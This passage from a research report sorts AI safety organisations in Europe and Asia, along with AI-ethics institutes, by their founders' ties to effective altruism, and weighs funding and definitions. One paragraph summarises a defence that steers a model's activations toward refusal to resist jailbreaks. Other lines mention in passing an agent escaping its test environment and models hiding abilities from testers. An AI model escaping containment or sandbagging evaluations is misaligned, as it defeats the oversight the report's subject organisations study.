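The Leverhulme grant is the best example of what a foundation without ties to the movement can do. Ten years of funding lets a centre hire people for several years and study questions that can't be answered quickly. Another British charity, the Nuffield Foundation, did something similar when it set up the Ada Lovelace Institute, which mostly studies AI's present effects on society. But the Leverhulme Trust gave its money to famous professors at four leading universities, and a 25-year-old with a plan for rating AI companies would have had little chance of getting it. If the ten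 years began when the centre opened, they are also almost over.

In May 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, invited bids for six contracts, worth €9 million in total, for technical help in assessing the most serious risks (MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025)). *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, an essay urging safety groups to bid, lists €1.8 million for work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and €2 million for work on cyberattacks. It argues that the field had been missing such opportunities.

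Some groups from the networks bid for these contracts and won. FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) that it would carry out the first contract over three years with SaferAI and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. CeSIA is working on the contract for harmful manipulation with Apart Research, Transluce and EquiStamp. Technopolis Group, a conventional consultancy, reported in *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026) that it was working on the part about effects on society.

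Neither public funding nor movement funding is therefore a reliable sign of whether an organisation had independent origins. The Commission was buying expertise in catastrophic risks from AI, and effective altruist donors had been paying people to acquire that expertise for years. Without those donors, the Commission would have had fewer bidders, and might have hired more firms like Technopolis or done without some of the work.

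The contracts also pay too little to sustain an organisation. If the contract for chemical and biological risks is worth €1.8 million, it comes to €600,000 a year for three partners and three subcontractors. Even a third of that would give SaferAI only €200,000 a year, enough for two or three researchers, who would have to spend their time on work the Commission ordered. SaferAI's leaders thought they could use at least another €2 million. The Commission also took about nine months from inviting bids to announcing the winners. An organisation normally needs staff and a record of similar work before it can bid, so another funder has to pay for its first year or two.

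National governments have bought smaller pieces of work in the same way. In October 2025 the British government paid SaferAI £63,542.92 to review how the UK's AI Security Institute assesses risks, according to the contract notice on Find a Tender (2025). It did not invite competing bids, stating that competition was absent for technical reasons. SaferAI had apparently become hard to replace in its speciality within about two years. The fee, roughly $85,000, was less than half of what Tallinn gave SaferAI that year without specifying a task.

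France has kept most of the work inside the state. In 2025 it created INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI and making it secure. INESIA links four existing public bodies, including the cybersecurity agency and the national testing laboratory, and has no legal structure of its own (Campus France). CeSIA says it advised the government on setting up a national evaluation body and has close links with the testing laboratory, but such advice may be unpaid. The EU's Erasmus+ programme has paid for some of the bootcamps. A German ministry has spent far more, but the money went to Bengio's LawZero.

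Campaigning is the hardest work to fund through government contracts. CeSIA wants binding rules to replace companies' voluntary promises, and it commissioned a poll in which 42% of French people wanted to pause AI development or slow it significantly, while 8% wanted to speed it up. The French government had serious reservations about the AI Act and wants France to be a centre of the AI industry, so it is unlikely to pay a nonprofit to publicise figures like these. A nonprofit that relied on government contracts might also hesitate to publish them.

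## Who founded Asia's AI safety organisations?

Governments and universities run many of Asia's best-known AI safety organisations, so these may not be independent nonprofits even when they have no connection to effective altruism. In China, for example, the scientist Yi Zeng founded an institute that a city government supervises. Smaller groups such as AI Safety Asia and Japan's AI Alignment Network are nonprofits, but their founders' histories are harder to trace.

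A nonprofit is a separate legal body that has its own board and can't pay its surplus to owners. A state-sponsored body is created or supervised by a government, which can usually replace its head or close it. Public money alone doesn't make an organisation state-sponsored, so LawZero doesn't count.

In China, a nonprofit has usually needed a government department or other official body to sponsor it before it could register, so registration there is weak evidence of independence. Knowing who appoints the director and whom the director reports to is more useful, but this is often hard to find out.

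### Yi Zeng's centre and institute

Yi Zeng is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research organisation. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* lists him as founding director of the Center for Long-term AI, which began in 2022, and founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), which opened in September 2024. He says on the website of BrainCog, his project for building AI modelled on the brain, that he wants AI that can live in harmony with people and nature.

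The Center for Long-term AI is best known for a survey in which 91% of Chinese respondents supported mandatory safety and ethics frameworks for AI models. TIME (2023) reported this alongside an American poll in which 62% of voters were concerned about AI, and cited Zeng's view that the two countries have similar attitudes to its risks. But the polls asked different questions, and people can easily support safety rules without being worried about AI.

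The centre's legal form, sponsors and number of staff are unclear. It could be a nonprofit, a unit of Zeng's institute at the academy, or a name that he and his colleagues use for some of their projects. The word "Long-term" in its name doesn't show that Zeng took anything from the longtermist movement.

Beijing-AISI belongs among the state-sponsored bodies because Beijing's municipal bureau of economy and information technology supervises it. It might still be registered as a nonprofit. It calls itself a "new type of research and development institution", and in China such institutions can register as nonprofits, public institutions or companies.

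Beijing-AISI says it is working with partners on ways to test the ethics and safety of AI systems, and on foundation models (large models that others can adapt) that are safe from the start. One of its publications, Jailbreak Antidote, describes a defence against jailbreaks. The researchers compared a model's internal activity when it read harmful and harmless requests, and used the difference to find a direction associated with refusal. They then pushed the model's activity in that direction as it answered. Changing about 5% of the internal state worked roughly as well as changing all of it.

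An operator can make the push stronger or weaker without retraining the model, so the method takes little compute. However, a strong push also makes the model refuse more harmless requests. The defence works only while the operator leaves it on, so it does little to protect open-weight models, the problem EleutherAI has been working on.

Zeng is also concerned with catastrophe. *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation* (Zeng, 2024), an essay he published as Beijing-AISI's director, calls for countries to prepare together for "potential catastrophic or existential risks" from advanced AI, with the United Nations as the main channel. The Chinese government also prefers to work through the UN. Zeng may simply agree, but his essay can't show whether an institute under a city department would be free to disagree.

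Yi Zeng's closest known tie to the networks is the China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance, which he co-directs, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Yi Zeng*. The other co-director is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's first executive director, according to the World Internet Conference's list *Leads of AI Safety and Governance Promotion Program* (2025). Neither source gives a date for the centre, but even if it came before 2022, it was a partnership between two academics, and Zeng has no known post in an effective altruist or rationalist organisation.

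Both of Zeng's organisations therefore count as founded outside the networks. If the partnership were treated as a slight tie, they would count as mixed, but Beijing-AISI would still be a state-sponsored body.

### China's answer to the safety institutes

In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of government AI safety institutes. The ten initial members included Japan, Singapore and South Korea but not China. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) suggests that China was absent from the network at least partly because it had no such institute. Individual Chinese experts did join some of the sessions. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter, reports that local governments in Beijing and Shanghai had already created similar bodies.

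The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) filled the gap in February 2025. It held its opening event during the AI Action Summit in Paris, under the description "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute". Its website listed eight members:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
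- the Institute of Automation, where Zeng works
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and the China Center for Information Industry Development, both research bodies linked to the government

Beijing-AISI was not on the list. The website also named ten experts but no director.

The most detailed account of CnAISDA's founding is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* by Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Communist Party documents. They single out three people: Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua and China's only Turing Award winner; and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet. CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

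Singer and his colleagues found that CnAISDA mostly represents China abroad and advises the government. The British and American institutes test companies' models themselves, but CnAISDA doesn't seem set up to do so, though some of its members do test models. CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory and the Beijing Academy have checked whether models produce text the Chinese government considers harmful to the country's image and whether they help users make dangerous chemicals. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* identifies five Chinese institutions that do the kind of work safety institutes do elsewhere, four of which are CnAISDA members or part of one.

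CnAISDA's leaders say the government supports it, and Singer and colleagues find this credible, but they could not establish the exact relationship. They think a coalition suits the government because it doesn't have to choose one institution over its rivals. It also leaves the government free to take advice on catastrophic risk without binding Chinese companies to anything. Singer and colleagues see a speech by Xi Jinping as a sign that CnAISDA may be influencing the leadership. A single speech is weak evidence of this, since Xi has many other advisers.

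None of the three leading figures has a known role in effective altruism or rationalism, though the movement's ideas may still have influenced them. Singer and his colleagues trace Chinese interest in AI safety to a few scientists in the late 2010s. They argue that events abroad then made it respectable, including the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk. People like Xue could cite that statement in Beijing, but CnAISDA's organisation and funding did not come from it.

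CnAISDA was founded outside effective altruist and rationalist networks, but it is better described as a state-sponsored network than as a nonprofit. A count of nonprofits should exclude it and its eight members, which existed before it and do many other things.

### Concordia AI

Brian Tse, who founded Concordia AI in 2020, had clearer ties to the movement than anyone above. According to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Brian Tse* (2025), he had been an investment banker at J.P. Morgan and a senior adviser to the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed nonprofit. GovAI's *Brian Tse* lists him as a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which was part of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute until 2021. He already had that title in 2019, when he spoke about cooperation between China and the West at EA Global, the effective altruists' main conference.

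Concordia is best described as mixed in origin, because an affiliation with a centre inside one of the core's oldest organisations is a stronger tie than a conference talk but a weaker one than a job. Concordia would belong to the core if the affiliation involved regular work.

Concordia, which has offices in Beijing and Singapore, calls itself a social enterprise, a term that both companies and charities use. It is unclear how Concordia is registered in either city, who funds it, or how much it earns, so a list of nonprofits should include it only with a warning that it may not be one.

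Concordia is mainly valuable as a channel between Chinese and Western researchers. Kwan Yee Ng, one of its managers, handles its dealings with the UN, the global AI safety summits and "Track II" dialogues, unofficial meetings in which experts can discuss what their governments can't yet say to each other (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *Kwan Yee Ng*). Ng also helped write the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which 30 countries supported. Before joining Concordia, she worked with Wang Jisi, a well-known scholar of international relations at Peking University.

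Tse can act as a go-between because he has standing in both China and the West. He advises the World AI Conference in Shanghai, sits on the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance, and is an expert for a think tank of the China Association for Science and Technology. His ties to effective altruism probably helped him in the West, where effective altruists held many of the jobs in AI governance, but would matter less in Beijing. In *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview for an American audience, The Cognitive Revolution presents him as someone who can explain the Chinese field to outsiders.

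Concordia can shape what Westerners know about Chinese AI safety through its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. A Western researcher who relies on it sees the parts of the field that Concordia considers relevant. The newsletter may leave out Chinese groups that work on other topics, though this is no reason to distrust it.

### Japan's AI Alignment Network

The AI Alignment Network (ALIGN) is a Japanese nonprofit that does research, runs events and tries to build a community around AI alignment. Its chair, Koichi Takahashi, introduced its directors in *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan* (2024). He works at Keio University and at RIKEN, Japan's national research institute. The co-founder, Ryota Kanai, runs Araya, an AI and neuroscience company. The other directors were Ippei Fujisawa of Araya, Yusuke Hayashi of the firm Digital Design, and Hiroshi Yamakawa, who chairs a group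 that promotes AI modelled on the whole brain.

ALIGN was probably founded in September 2023. Takahashi's slides from a June 2024 talk give the date as September 2024, but by the time of the talk ALIGN had already held webinars and a contest, and about 100 people were active in its Slack workspace. The slides also date the Future of Life Institute to 2024, ten years too late.

Academics in Japan began meeting to discuss AI and society in about 2015, and Takahashi was among the experts who worked on the government's draft guidelines for AI research in 2017. But he says the discussion mostly concerned immediate problems such as bias, privacy and copyright, and few Japanese researchers worked on alignment. ALIGN wanted more of them to do so, and in July 2024 planned to launch what it called the first introductory alignment course in Japanese.

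The founders of AI Alignment Network (ALIGN) also have a wider idea of alignment than most of the EA-lineage core. Takahashi distinguishes between making a single model do what its developer or users want and making a whole society of people and AI systems work well together. One of ALIGN's projects uses mathematics to study whether a system of humans, ordinary AI and superhuman AI can settle into a stable state. In January 2026 ALIGN opened a chapter on "intelligence symbiosis", based on a manifesto that argues that humans and AIs should flourish together and protect each other's well-being. Critics could fairly object that a society-wide balance doesn't help if the individual systems can't be trusted.

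Kanai had one connection to people near the networks before ALIGN. In 2023 Araya and Conjecture, Connor Leahy's company, held Japan's first AI alignment conference. *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem* describes a two-day event for 30 to 40 people, meant to interest Japanese researchers in the subject. The conference may have led to ALIGN. This tie is about as strong as Leahy's own tie to the networks before EleutherAI, so ALIGN also has mixed origins, though only just. Anyone who regards Conjecture as an ordinary company would say ALIGN was founded outside the networks.

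Dan Hendrycks, the head of the Center for AI Safety, became an outside adviser to ALIGN but is not listed as a founder. The discussion group AI Safety Tokyo, founded in January 2023, says it works alongside both ALIGN and Effective Altruism Japan. That shows friendly contact, but there is no sign that the local effective altruists helped start ALIGN.

It isn't clear who first funded ALIGN, and the initial funding may have been very small. In *Case for funding AI safety in Japan*, Esa Koskinen puts its budget at close to zero and lists six board members. Koskinen is a volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo and is asking for donations, so he has a reason to emphasise how little money there is. But he spent about 120 hours on the figures, published his spreadsheet and asked for corrections. He estimates that without new funding, Japan's safety groups, excluding the state's institute, would together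 employ the equivalent of 2.5 full-time people in 2027.

The government-run Japan AI Safety Institute has much more money. The government launched it in February 2024 inside an agency that promotes information technology. The institute's funding rose from ¥380 million in one supplementary budget to ¥8.8 billion (about $56 million) in the next, and by April 2026 it had 31 staff, some of whom also had other jobs. It publishes guides to testing models and has an agreement with Anthropic. It runs no grant programme, Koskinen reports, and the government's money for outside safety research goes through schemes designed for companies and consortia.

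A volunteer at ALIGN therefore can't easily get public money in Japan, even though the government is spending a lot on AI safety. Koskinen thinks the trade ministry, which oversees the institute, mostly wants to attract investment in AI. He also suggests that the institute's leaders have little time because of their jobs at technology companies, and that these jobs could create conflicts of interest. Koskinen is an outsider, but he based these judgements partly on conversations with people at the institute. The institute has no grant programme, which is enough to explain why it hasn't given ALIGN a grant.

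### AI Safety Asia

Edward Tsoi and Lyantoniette Chua founded AI Safety Asia in 2024 to bring together officials and researchers across the region. Tsoi had run the Asia-Pacific business of a start-up, founded a Hong Kong charity for education in Myanmar and served on the board of Amnesty International Hong Kong, according to the World Economic Forum's *Tsoi Mang Hin*. He has no known earlier role in effective altruism.

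Chua's case is less certain. Her entry in The Org, a business directory, lists several posts at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, the civil rights group where Encode's founder had a summer fellowship. It also says she helps teach a course at the Center for AI Safety. That would be a slight tie to effective altruist and rationalist networks if she began before 2024, but the entry gives no dates. For now, this report counts AI Safety Asia as founded outside these networks, but evidence that she began teaching before 2024 could change its classification to mixed.

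The only grant known from the group's first year is $300 for web hosting. Shi Hao Lee, its technical lead, raised the money from BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses and came out of effective altruism. In *SEA Observatory*, Lee later asked donors on Manifund for about $120,000 to build a public database of AI laws in Southeast Asia, but nobody gave anything. The group also planned to ask Open Philanthropy for more funding. The $300 was for one project, so it is weak evidence of who paid the group's other costs.

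Effective altruists from the Philippines took part in AI Safety Asia after it was founded. WhiteBox Research, a Manila group whose co-founder Brian Tan had also co-founded EA Philippines, supported an online discussion in October 2024. A state research agency also supported it, according to DOST-ASTI's *AI Safety* (2024). In 2025, raymundbermejo, a former part-time organiser for EA Philippines, helped AI Safety Asia reorganise, hire people and raise money, according to his profile on the Effective Altruism Forum.

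By then the group was producing more substantial work. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, published the group's report, *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025). The group also developed the Paris Peace Forum's *RAISE SEA* (2025), a tool that lets Southeast Asian leaders work through imagined crises, from mass job losses to accidents with misaligned AI.

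More funding followed in January 2026. AI Safety Asia's *AI Crisis Convening at India AI Impact Summit 2026* requested between $60,000 and $100,000 for a 55-minute session for ministers and private follow-up calls. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which also supports CeSIA, offered the full amount. Stuart Russell was to give the main speech, and Indonesia's deputy digital minister had agreed to speak. AI Safety Asia hoped a senior official would back at least one proposal, which would be a good return on $100,000 if the official then acted on it.

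AI Safety Asia probably began without the effective altruism movement and later came to depend partly on its people and donors. AI Safety Hong Kong, by contrast, involved the movement from the start. In a Manifund application, it lists Kenneth Chan, the managing director of Effective Altruism Hong Kong, as a team member.

### A university centre in Singapore

Singapore's AI Safety Institute is part of Nanyang Technological University. In 2022 the government and the National Research Foundation put S$50 million into a research centre there, the Digital Trust Centre, and in 2024 the government made it the country's safety institute. Its head, Lam Kwok Yan, is a cybersecurity professor with no known role in effective altruism, and there is no sign that local effective altruists took part.

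The Singapore AI Safety Institute's founders and initial funding came from outside effective altruist and rationalist networks, but it is not a nonprofit in its own right. A public university houses it, and the government gave it its task. It also does broader research than those networks do, studying how people become emotionally dependent on AI systems or stop thinking for themselves when they use them. It works with other Southeast Asian countries on testing.

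The Singapore AI Safety Hub is separate from the government institute with a similar name. It offers shared offices, training and briefings for civil servants. The former EA Philippines organiser who helped AI Safety Asia now manages the hub's operations part-time. Treating the two organisations as one would wrongly link effective altruist staff to the institute or government funding to the hub.

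### Ties that English-language records miss

English-language lists of the field miss many Asian institutes, and translation makes the rest hard to count. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* points out that CnAISDA's Chinese name ends in the word for "network". Its English name ends in "Association". The Chinese name also puts development before safety. The organisation's English website reverses that order, but Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance keeps it in *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). DigiChina found another website with the same Chinese name and a third English version.

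The Chinese word *anquan* is harder to interpret because it means both "safety" and "security". A national standards committee used it in February 2024 for generative AI rules covering matters such as content that violates "core socialist values", and that September for a framework covering biological misuse and loss of control over AI. Searching for it therefore turns up censors and network engineers as well as people who worry about catastrophe, and researchers have to read the documents to tell them apart.

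Personal ties are harder still to find. A student in Shanghai would probably have discussed effective altruism on WeChat, a messaging service that search engines barely cover. In *How can we promote AI alignment in Japan*, a LessWrong discussion, one Japanese participant said they had used a translation program.

The visible ties tend to belong to people who dealt with Western institutions. Kenneth Chan's is easy to find because his group asked for money on an English-language website and described its team there, and Tse's is visible because Oxford gave him a title.

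Beijing-AISI, CnAISDA and the Singapore institute can be firmly excluded from a count, because none of them is an independent nonprofit. The verdicts on Concordia and ALIGN are less firm, since each depends on how much weight one gives to a known tie. The verdicts on AI Safety Asia and the Center for Long-term AI are the weakest, because they rest on the absence of a record that might never have been kept.

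## Do institutes that study AI's present harms count as AI safety organisations?

AI Now, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) mostly study harms that AI systems already cause, such as unfair hiring decisions. None of their founders has a known role in effective altruism or the rationalist community, and some openly criticise both. If these institutes count as AI safety organisations, they are clearer examples of ones founded outside those networks than EleutherAI or Japan's ALIGN.

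Many similar institutes exist, so including them could greatly change the count. If a list had 80 organisations from the core and 20 from outside it, adding 30 institutes that study present harms would raise the outside share from 20% to 38%.

### Three institutes and their first money

Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, and Meredith Whittaker, who led a research group at Google, launched AI Now at New York University in November 2017 (NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*). In July 2017, AI Now was one of seven organisations that shared $1.7 million from a fund whose donors included the Knight Foundation, Omidyar Network and LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman (MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects*). The Ford Foundation approved $250,000 that October for a post in civil rights research.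 InfluenceWatch also lists Microsoft Research and DeepMind among past funders. The AI Now Institute says it has been independent since mid-2022 and accepts no corporate money. It mainly publishes policy research on surveillance and the power of large technology companies.

The July round also funded interpretability work at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, whose founders included Nick Bostrom. At least in 2017, then, one group of donors supported both communities.

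The Nuffield Foundation worked with bodies such as the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute to set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018, and funded it with £5 million over five years. The institute studies how governments and public services use AI. For example, it designed an impact assessment for researchers who wanted medical images from the National Health Service to train their models.

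Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, founded DAIR in December 2021, a year after Google forced her out in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. DAIR started with $3.7 million from donors including the MacArthur and Ford foundations, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundations. Its researchers have used satellite images to study the legacy of apartheid in South African townships, and have worked with the low-paid people who label data for AI companies.

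### The argument for a broad definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini make the most detailed case for counting such work as AI safety. They begin by observing that many safety researchers would agree that their field tries to prevent harm from AI, but in practice often treat research on bias or privacy as marginal. Besides this broad definition and a narrow one that covers only catastrophes, Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider a third, which treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. Safety engineers look for hazards in engineered systems and try to reduce them.

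They ask which of the three definitions would be best to adopt, whatever people use now. They want a definition that explains why the field's standard projects belong together and that helps reduce harm.

They argue that the catastrophe definition explains the field badly. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and much of it has no special connection to catastrophe. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because its training text contained both. The engineering definition leaves out philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power, which is central to the field but uses no engineering methods. A definition broader than preventing harm would include projects with no common purpose.

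Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities to see which definition of AI safety would reduce harm most. The first supports whatever projects it expects to prevent the most harm, and sends governments the experts who know most about preventing it. The second considers only catastrophes and the third only engineering, so both rule out some useful projects and experts in advance. In the second community, two teams could run similar experiments on today's models, but only the team that linked its results to future systems would count as doing safety research. They also fear that companies could use a narrow definition to talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

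Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider the objection that the first community would pay less attention to catastrophes. They reply that it would still put work on catastrophes first if that work prevented the most harm, but would no longer do so automatically. If other work prevented more harm, putting catastrophes first would make people less safe.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because the first community does best largely due to Harding and Kirk-Giannini's stipulation that it ranks projects by the harm they are expected to prevent. Nobody can reliably estimate that for a disaster that has never happened, so real funders might favour harms they can measure. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves suspect that work on catastrophes would not come out ahead, which is what their opponents fear.

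Their definition also covers only part of these institutes' work. It applies to research projects, not organisations, and excludes work that mainly aims at something other than reducing harm, such as justice for people whom an algorithm has wronged. AI Now's concerns include the "consolidation of power in very few companies". Research on the harm this causes would count as safety work, but research on whether anyone is entitled to so much power probably would not.

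Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who had run the White House science office, had already called the field's technical agenda inadequate in their 2023 *Science* editorial "AI safety on whose terms?" They argued that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies AI together with the people and institutions that use it, could limit its present and future dangers. They also pointed out that companies were cutting teams that dealt with current harms while reportedly investing heavily in AI safety.

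If Lazar and Nelson are right, the Ada Lovelace Institute does work that AI safety needs and that a purely technical laboratory would miss. But a safety laboratory could also take a sociotechnical approach to catastrophe, so their argument doesn't show which organisations belong in the field. Lazar also commented in detail on a draft of Harding and Kirk-Giannini's paper, so his and Nelson's argument is not fully independent support for it.

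The overlap in practical work is perhaps a better reason to include the institutes. In a 2024 report on how companies test large models, the Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that testing a model is not enough to show that it is safe, because much depends on how people use it. Safety researchers in the core would mostly agree. Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, is a safety engineer, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite her work as an example of the engineering approach. Audits and incident reports also matter to both communities. A public register of AI failures could record both a wrongful arrest caused by facial recognition and an agent that escaped its test environment.

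AI Now has also sought influence over official work on safety. In March 2024 it joined the American Civil Liberties Union, Mozilla and others in signing a letter to Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, about the government's new AI Safety Institute. The signatories insisted that dealing with AI's theoretical risks begins with the ways it is hurting people now, according to Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024). They tried to shape the safety institute rather than ask the government to set up a separate body for present harms.

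### What the institutes think of the label

Leaders of the AI Now Institute often treat "AI safety" as other people's work and criticise how it is done. The institute's *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* criticises "today's AI safety efforts, led primarily by industry technologists". It argues that these efforts weaken the kind of standards that have long governed nuclear systems, and that "speculative concerns" about existential risk help justify putting untested AI into military use.

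Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak, who run AI Now, objected to the focus on extinction. They wrote in *The AI Debate Is Happening in a Cocoon*, a 2023 article for The Atlantic: "The risks posed by new technologies are not science fiction. They are real." At the end of that year's AI safety summit in Britain, Kak warned of "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors", a remark the AI Now Institute reproduces from Politico.

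Gebru has been blunter, titling a 2022 essay in WIRED *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*. She and Émile Torres later coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies, including rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they trace partly to eugenics. Listing her institute beside MIRI without mentioning these criticisms would be odd.

Still, these are mostly objections to how companies and effective altruists use the word. AI Now's report defends an older idea of safety, and the institute employs a senior adviser on "safety and security". According to the AI Now Institute, when Anthropic loosened its main safety pledge in February 2026, Khlaaf told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that the company had always fallen short in preventing human harm. A watchdog from the core might have made much the same complaint. An organisation's description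 of itself is also weak evidence of what it does, since an AI company can put "safety" in its mission statement without being a safety nonprofit.

The difference in subject is a stronger reason to leave the institutes out. Work on hiring software doesn't teach researchers how to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities from testers, or how to stop it from helping someone make a biological weapon. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* reports that for most of the decade before the label broadened, only a small group concerned with catastrophe used the term "AI safety", and researchers on bias and surveillance thought of their fields as entirely separate. Someone who attended a meeting about the broader definition told Semafor that the change might make preventing bioweapons look as partisan as content moderation.

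The two groups have also disagreed about whether loss of control is a serious risk. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes this as one of the main differences between them. People who work on alignment generally expect that someone will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control, while people who work on AI ethics have tended to see this as very unlikely or impossible for the foreseeable future. Many of their disputes about money and regulation follow from this disagreement. Fixing biased software can look futile if uncontrollable AI is coming, but if it isn't, research on it takes money and attention from people whom AI is hurting now.

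Bristow and colleagues warn against reducing the debate to two camps, because many people agree with parts of both. Both camps also support many of the same policies and tend to think that technology companies neglect their responsibilities.

The history of the word "safety" doesn't clearly favour either side. Fearnley and Habli, of the University of York, compare its use in AI with its meaning in safety science. They argue that it has expanded to cover both systemic injustice and existential risk, so organisations focused on existential risk may have no better claim to it than AI Now.

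### How much the two research communities overlap

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh studied how often researchers in AI ethics and AI safety engage with each other's concerns. They collected 3,555 papers up to July 2025, including 1,775 ethics papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. No peer-reviewed conference deals only with AI safety, so they drew the 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from the work of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

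A language model then gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how directly it discussed the other field's positions and one for how far it combined the concerns of both fields. Of all the papers, 95.4% scored below 3 on both scales and so counted as disengaged. Only 59 papers scored high on both, a category Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call critical bridging. Another 72 combined the two fields' concerns without much discussion of their disagreements, and 32 attacked the other field.

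Three-quarters of the ethics papers never mentioned safety, and 60% of the safety papers never mentioned ethics. Few papers in either field attacked the other, though ethics papers did so more often (1.48% against 0.34%).

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but the scores behind the 95.4% figure don't distinguish refusal from irrelevance. A paper on the internal circuits of a language model, for example, has no particular reason to discuss facial recognition. The scores are also uncertain. When the researchers checked 272 papers, their scores at first agreed only moderately with the scoring model's (0.48 and 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the later figures are not a fully independent check.

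AI ethics and AI safety share more subjects than their low level of engagement with each other suggests. Both study how to explain a model's decisions, whether benchmarks measure what they claim to, and how people misuse AI. But they often have different aims. Ethics researchers, for instance, want explanations that someone refused a loan could act on, while safety researchers want explanations that help them monitor and control the model. Many of the papers that engaged with both fields discussed whose values an AI system should follow, but almost none dealt with technical robustness, such as resistance to attacks.

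An earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), concluded that safety research covers a wide range of risks and is not mainly about existential risk. But it relied mostly on peer-reviewed work, and much of the core's research first appears on forums and company websites, so the review would make the field look broader than it does from inside the core.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics. They used keywords and a language model to select the papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They report that 83.1% of collaborations took place within one field. The figure was 73.5% for collaborations involving safety researchers and 68.2% for those involving ethics researchers.

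Those three percentages are exactly consistent if the calculation leaves out authors whose papers matched keywords from both fields. Such authors made up 51% of the network, which included only people with at least two papers. Some may have had little to do with the other field, since a single keyword could put them in the mixed group. But if Roytburg and Miller did leave them out, the 83.1% figure measures how separate the specialists are without counting many of the people who connect them.

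Roytburg and Miller also emphasise that a few authors connect the two fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration would exist in any network with a few very prolific authors. The gap between the fields is real but modest. Roytburg and Miller's best evidence for it is that 16.9% of safety and ethics researchers could reach one another through five or fewer co-authorships, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

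Both studies measure researchers and papers, not institutes, and they miss most of AI Now's policy reports. The studies support treating the two communities as distinct, but they don't show that only one works on safety.

### A rule for the count

The best solution is to give two totals, a narrow one that leaves out institutes studying present harms and a broad one that includes them. The narrow total can show whether people outside the effective altruist and rationalist networks have managed to start organisations that work on catastrophic risk, the subject those networks took up. The broad total can show how much of the organised effort to prevent harm from AI came from outside them.

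The narrow total should include organisations with a continuing programme on loss of control, mass-casualty misuse or similar dangers. One report on the subject isn't enough. The broad total should add organisations that mainly try to prevent other harms from AI, whether or not they accept the label "safety". AI Now, the Ada Lovelace Institute, DAIR and the Human Line Project would appear only in the broad total. Encode would appear in both, because it moved from work on biased software to work on laws for the most powerful models. Funding comparisons should make the same split, since large foundations spend a lot on work about AI's effects on society.

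An institute must also be a nonprofit in its own right to be counted in either total. AI Now is one today, although it began inside a university. The Ada Lovelace Institute is part of the Nuffield Foundation, so a strict count would exclude it even under the broad definition.

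## How many AI safety nonprofits were founded outside these networks?

The best public list of AI safety organisations includes about 60 independent nonprofits that work on catastrophic risk. At least 5 of them began outside the effective altruist and rationalist networks, and another 5 have mixed origins. The true number is probably higher, because it is hard to tell whether the founders of 24 others came from those networks. We made this count ourselves because we found no published one that sorts organisations by their founders' backgrounds.

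### The list and its rivals

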